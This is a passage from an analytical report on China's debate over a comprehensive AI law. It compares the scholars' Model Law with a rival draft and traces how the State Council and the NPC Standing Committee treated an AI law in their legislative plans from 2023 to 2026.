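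Chatfield would follow a familiar procedure but face much higher penalties. Filing is already routine for chatbots. Bird & Bird's *China TMT* (2025) reports that the internet regulator announced another 73 filed generative AI services in late 2025, along with 35 registered ones. If Chatfield earned 2 billion yuan a year, it could be fined 80 million yuan for a serious violation of the Model Law. Article 64 caps the fine for obtaining a filing with false information at only 100,000 yuan, so a company that lied in its filing might pay less than one that refused to file.

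Benchlab is a test case for Zhou's argument that a general law would cover what the existing rules leave out. Under the proposed law, Benchlab would have safety duties for the first time, including outside supervision of its model. But it would not have to file, so the regulator might not know the model existed until Benchlab published its yearly report.

Adding powerful foundation models to the negative list would solve that problem, since Benchlab would then need a permit before training. But the penalty for training without one would still be weak. Article 63 caps the fine at 4% of the previous year's revenue, with no fixed amount as an alternative, so a laboratory with no revenue would pay nothing. The regulator could still order it to stop.

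### The rival draft and "critical AI"

Zhang, Yang and other scholars from seven universities published a competing bill, *Artificial Intelligence Law of the People's Republic of China* (2024), on 16 March 2024, a month before version 2.0. Their bill would not require permits. It would place heavier duties on "critical AI" and regulate most other AI more lightly.

Zhang explains in Yang and colleagues that critical AI covers AI used in critical infrastructure, AI that greatly affects a person's life, freedom or dignity, and foundation models above a certain level of capability. Companies responsible for critical AI would have to assess and disclose risks and prepare for emergencies. They would also be presumed at fault if it caused harm, whereas people harmed by ordinary AI would have to prove fault. The Model Law presumes fault in both cases.

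Companies can learn more from these categories than from Article 23. Gridwell could see from the bill that its product was critical, without waiting for a regulator's list. But the capability level for foundation models is still undefined, and the regulator would adjust the detailed classifications over time.

The rival draft from Zhang's group would also exempt scientific research and free open-source AI from the law, while Zhou offers open-source developers only conditional relief from liability. Gridwell could start work without a permit under the rival draft, and Benchlab might avoid regulation altogether if its training counted as scientific research.

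## The government's AI law agenda from 2023 to 2026

The Model Law and its rival are both scholars' proposals. The legislative work plans of the State Council and the NPC Standing Committee are the best public record of how each institution has treated the idea of an AI law.

| Year | State Council plan | Standing Committee plan |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | "Draft Artificial Intelligence Law" (人工智能法草案), among the bills it was preparing to submit | No AI law reported |
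| 2024 | The same | Legislative projects on "the healthy development of artificial intelligence" (人工智能健康发展), among preparatory projects |
| 2025 | "Advance legislative work on the healthy development of artificial intelligence" (推进人工智能健康发展立法工作), in the general text only | Same AI wording as 2024 |
| 2026 | "Speed up comprehensive legislation on the healthy development of artificial intelligence" (加快推进人工智能健康发展综合性立法), in the general text only | Same AI wording as 2024 |

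### A named draft in 2023 and 2024

The State Council released its 2023 legislative plan on 6 June. The annex, *《国务院2023年度立法工作计划》明确的立法项目及负责起草的单位* (2023) ("Legislative Projects and Drafting Units"), first lists 17 bills that the council meant to submit to the Standing Committee, with the departments responsible for drafting each one. The next paragraph lists 34 bills that the council was only preparing to submit, including the AI law, and names no drafter for any of them.

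Some press coverage treated this as a firmer commitment. In the South China Morning Post report *China to draw up AI regulation in 2023*, Feng (2023) counted the draft AI law among more than 50 measures up for review. That figure probably combines the two lists, since the 17 bills and the 34 add up to 51.

The Standing Committee had finished its own 2023 plan in April. According to NPC Observer's *China’s National Legislature Releases 2023 Legislative Plan* (2023), the committee scheduled 35 bills for review and named 25 more as backups. The summary mentions no AI law.

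In September 2023 the Standing Committee published its plan for the five years to 2028. None of the 130 projects is an AI law, although they include a telecommunications law and a law to promote the digital economy. AI appears once, in a general clause after the first category. Under that clause, the committee may schedule unlisted bills where the Party's decisions require them, including to advance "the healthy development of artificial intelligence" (translation by NPC Observer, 2023).

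The clause means that an AI law would not have to wait for the next five-year plan. But the Party's central leadership must approve these plans, and it approved this one three months after the State Council had named a draft AI law. Even the third category, for subjects that need more study, covers data ownership and internet governance but does not mention AI. At this point, the State Council was plainly further along on an AI law than the legislature.

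In May 2024 the State Council planned to submit 21 bills and to write or revise 30 administrative regulations (China IP Law Update, *China's State Council Releases 2024 Legislative Work Plan*, 2024). The draft AI law was again only in preparation (Geopolitechs, 2024).

The Standing Committee's 2024 plan listed AI among its preparatory projects. Most entries are named laws, but AI comes at the end, in a phrase about "legislative projects" in areas such as the tax system, internet governance and the healthy development of AI. Under the plan, "the relevant parties" are to do the research and drafting, and deliberation depends on circumstances. This wording allows for one AI law, several narrower ones, or amendments to existing statutes.

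### What dropped out in 2025

The State Council's 2025 legislative plan, issued with the notice *国务院办公厅关于印发《国务院2025年度立法工作计划》的通知* (2025), lists 16 bills for submission and 25 in preparation, but the AI law is in neither group. All that remains is one short sentence about advancing AI legislation, at the end of a paragraph on science, education and culture.

Trivium China's *Still no timeline for an AI Law* (2025) observed that the law had not advanced "on the priority ladder". Judging by the published lists, its priority had dropped a level. However, the State Council marked the public text as abridged, so the full version may have contained more about AI.

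The change from "law" to "legislation" matters because the State Council's plans cover administrative regulations as well as bills. The 2025 plan contained an almost identical sentence about advancing legislation on outward investment. *China State Council's 2026 Legislative Work Plan* (2026), which includes a translation in China IP Law Update, lists outward investment as the subject of a planned State Council regulation. AI legislation could also become a regulation, which would only partly meet Zhou Hui's case for a statute.

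The Standing Committee's 2025 plan kept the AI wording of its 2024 plan, so the slowdown happened because the State Council pulled back, not the legislature.

Two other bills had passed by the spring of 2026. The law on national development planning was on the State Council's preparatory list in 2023, as was the AI law, and on the Standing Committee's in 2024. It had the advantage, however, of a place in the top category of the five-year plan. The law on ethnic unity was only in the second category and was missing from the 2024 annual plan.

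The telecommunications law, by contrast, has stayed in preparation throughout. An AI law could follow either course. Its position in a list is weak evidence of which, because bills can move quickly once the leadership wants them.

Finance is a closer comparison. In 2024 the Standing Committee mentioned a "comprehensive law" on finance in the same sentence as AI. By 2025 this had become a named bill, the Financial Law, awaiting its first reading, and the 2026 plan still lists it at that stage. AI has not progressed from a subject to a named bill in the Standing Committee's plans.

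### Stated and inferred reasons

The State Council did not explain in its 2025 plan why it had dropped the draft law. The closest thing to an official explanation had come from the legislature about six weeks earlier, when an official said he saw no urgency for a comprehensive law. MLex identifies him as Zhou Guangquan, a vice chairperson of the NPC's Constitution and Law Committee and dean of Tsinghua University Law School. He accepted that AI needed regulation but wanted more research and a gradual approach.

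Zhou Guangquan was also reluctant to model a Chinese law on the EU's AI Act, which sets duties according to risk. Zhou Hui rejects risk tiers too, which weakens this as an objection to his draft.

These remarks help explain why the legislature was in no hurry. However, Zhou Guangquan was not speaking for the State Council, and the remarks do not show why it took a bill off its own list.

A year later, in March 2026, another member of the same committee, Xu Anbiao, told Global Times (2026) that work on AI legislation had been continuing, but that officials still needed to study "at which level" and in what form to legislate. He also called AI legislation a global problem that required a balance between regulating the industry and supporting it. Zhou Hui's central claim is that China needs a statute, and Xu's remarks suggest that officials had not yet decided whether it does.

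Anything beyond this is inference. Both 2025 plans include a general policy of using pilot schemes where conditions are not yet ripe for legislation. Officials may have thought that AI was such a case, but neither plan applies the policy to AI by name. Other plausible motives are the EU's difficulties, which Yao Xu emphasises, and the usefulness of narrow rules, which Zhi Zhenfeng emphasises. But both scholars were arguing about what China should do, not reporting why the State Council had changed its plan.

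The legislature's staff seem to have changed their approach little. Wang Hongyu, who heads the research office of the Standing Committee's Legislative Affairs Commission, gave a keynote speech on AI legislation in July 2024, when the draft law was still on the State Council's list. MLex's *China signals tailored approach to AI law as new risks mount* finds both new priorities and continuity with earlier thinking in Wang's later remarks.

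### Narrower rules in the meantime

While the general law was pending, regulators kept adding rules for particular problems. In March 2025 the Cyberspace Administration and three other departments issued measures on labelling AI-generated content, which took effect on 1 September 2025. The measures build on the labelling duty in the 2022 rules on synthetic media. Services that generate content must embed a label in the file's data. If the content might mislead people, they must also add a label that people can see or hear. Platforms that distribute the content must check for the embedded label.

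Labelling suits the sector-first approach well, because the problem is specific and regulators can say exactly what companies must do.

The revision of the Cybersecurity Law, by contrast, was in the top category of the five-year plan and on the Standing Committee's list for first readings in both 2024 and 2025. The revised law was in force by 1 January 2026, less than nine months after the committee finalized its 2025 plan. The legislature could therefore put AI into a statute quite quickly when a suitable bill was already under way.

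Zhi told Legal Daily that the new AI provision provides a solid legal basis for the technology's healthy development, but the provision falls well short of what Zhou Hui proposes.

### The revival from December 2025

On 24 December 2025, Legal Daily published an article by Shi Jianzhong, a vice president of China University of Political Science and Law and a senior government adviser, urging China to move ahead with AI legislation. According to MLex's *Top China legal adviser calls for advancing AI lawmaking* (2025), the article rekindled the debate. Also on 24 December, the Standing Committee's leaders approved their 2026 plan in principle. They revised the plan the following April, but the AI item kept its 2024 wording.

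Officials returned to AI legislation at the NPC's annual session in March 2026, mostly promising to study it. The justice minister, He Rong, said the government would speed up its study of legislation on AI and other fields that year, according to Caixin's *中国将加快推进人工智能基础性综合性立法* (2026) ("China to Speed Up Basic and Comprehensive AI Legislation"). The Standing Committee's work report also promised more research on AI legislation.

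Delegates had a familiar disagreement over national AI legislation. Li Shiliang, a lawyer and NPC deputy, told Global Times that the existing rules were fragmented and lacked a higher-ranking law to set common principles and divide responsibilities, an argument close to Zhou Hui's. He Jie, a member of China's top political advisory body, preferred to let places such as Shenzhen legislate first and to draw national lessons gradually.

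Both institutions published their 2026 plans on 11 May, as Xinhua's *China outlines legislative priorities for 2026* (2026) reported. The State Council's new sentence is stronger than the one from 2025 because it replaces "advance" with "speed up" and adds the word "comprehensive".

The rest of the sentence commits the government to legislation on data, computing power, algorithms, property rights, cybersecurity and supply chains, and on important uses of AI. The State Council therefore plans to work on general and narrow legislation at the same time. Supporters of either approach can cite the plan, and Zhi did so in July while still arguing for sector rules first.

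However, the AI law did not return to the State Council's lists in 2026. It is not among the 14 bills for submission or the 28 in preparation, and none of the 24 planned administrative regulations is about AI. The 2023 and 2024 plans at least named a draft law. The Standing Committee's 2026 plan still has AI at the end of its preparatory projects, now next to agricultural support and online violence.

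"Comprehensive legislation" is also a looser term than "comprehensive law", which the Standing Committee had used for finance. It need not mean a single statute, either here or in the title of Zhou Hui's 2025 article.

Later statements made a single basic law seem somewhat more likely:

- On 27 May Wu Zeng, a deputy justice minister, said that the government would speed up "research on and advancement of" comprehensive AI legislation, according to China Central Television's *我国将加快研究推进人工智能健康发展综合性立法、低空经济立法等* (2026). Research, which the State Council's sentence had left out, was back.
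- On 31 July the National Development and Reform Commission, the state planning agency, held a press conference. The headline of IT Home's *国家发改委：将加快《人工智能法》立法进程* (2026) has the agency speeding up the "Artificial Intelligence Law" by name. The article's account of what the spokesman, Jiang Yi, said is about risk monitoring and emergency response, so the headline is thin evidence that he used the law's name.
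- On 23 October the Party's commission for cybersecurity and informatization issued a five-year plan that groups AI with telecommunications, cybercrime and other subjects for "basic legislation". For driverless vehicles it asks only for more research, according to Beijing News's *《国家信息化“十五五”规划》印发* (2026).
- On 3 November Wang Ruomeng, a deputy department head at the planning agency, spoke of legislation that would be both "basic" and "comprehensive" and would form the main framework of an AI legal system. Wang also promised faster work on rules for data, computing power, algorithms and important uses.

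The most informative new word is "basic", which in Chinese legal usage suggests a law that other rules are based on. Zhou Hui wants roughly that role for his proposed law. But Wang also spoke of first summing up China's experience with AI governance, much as Zhi recommends.

By November, the justice ministry, the planning agency and a senior Party commission had all backed some form of general AI legislation, which was broader official support than the single entry of 2023 had shown. The reported statements still included no drafting body, submission date or published text. Caixin wrote on 4 November that China had no unified national AI statute. In October it had covered a new proposal from Zhejiang University, so scholars were still writing their own complete AI laws three years after Zhou's first version.

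### The personal information precedent

A scholars' draft can have little influence on the law that China eventually passes. Zhou Hanhua's team drafted a personal information law in 2005 at the request of a government office, but little of that draft survived in the statute that took effect in 2021. In a note to its translation, DigiChina calls the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences' Model Law an "unofficial scholars' draft", and no available source reports that a government body commissioned it.

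One case is not enough to predict how long an AI law will take, and the ethnic unity law shows that the legislature can act much faster. The precedent is more useful as a reason not to assume that the official bill will follow the Model Law's articles.

There is also no good evidence that Zhou's group put the AI law on the agenda. The State Council named the draft law ten weeks before version 1.0 came out. The title of Zhou's article from the end of 2025 contains the same term for comprehensive legislation that the State Council used the following May, but this doesn't show that Zhou influenced the State Council, and other scholars use the term too.

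His group may have influenced the official work in less visible ways. Some of the people who worked on version 2.0 were government advisers on AI legislation. In its 2026 plan, the Standing Committee also promises closer contact with think tanks and research institutes, so that lawmakers can use their findings more. However, no available source reports that official drafters have used Zhou's text.

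The State Council's plan can show when an outside body has a formal drafting role. The 2026 plan lists the China Law Society, an association of legal scholars and practitioners, as joint drafter of a regulation on supply chain security. It lists no drafter for the AI law because it lists drafters only for numbered bills and regulations, and the AI law is not one of them.
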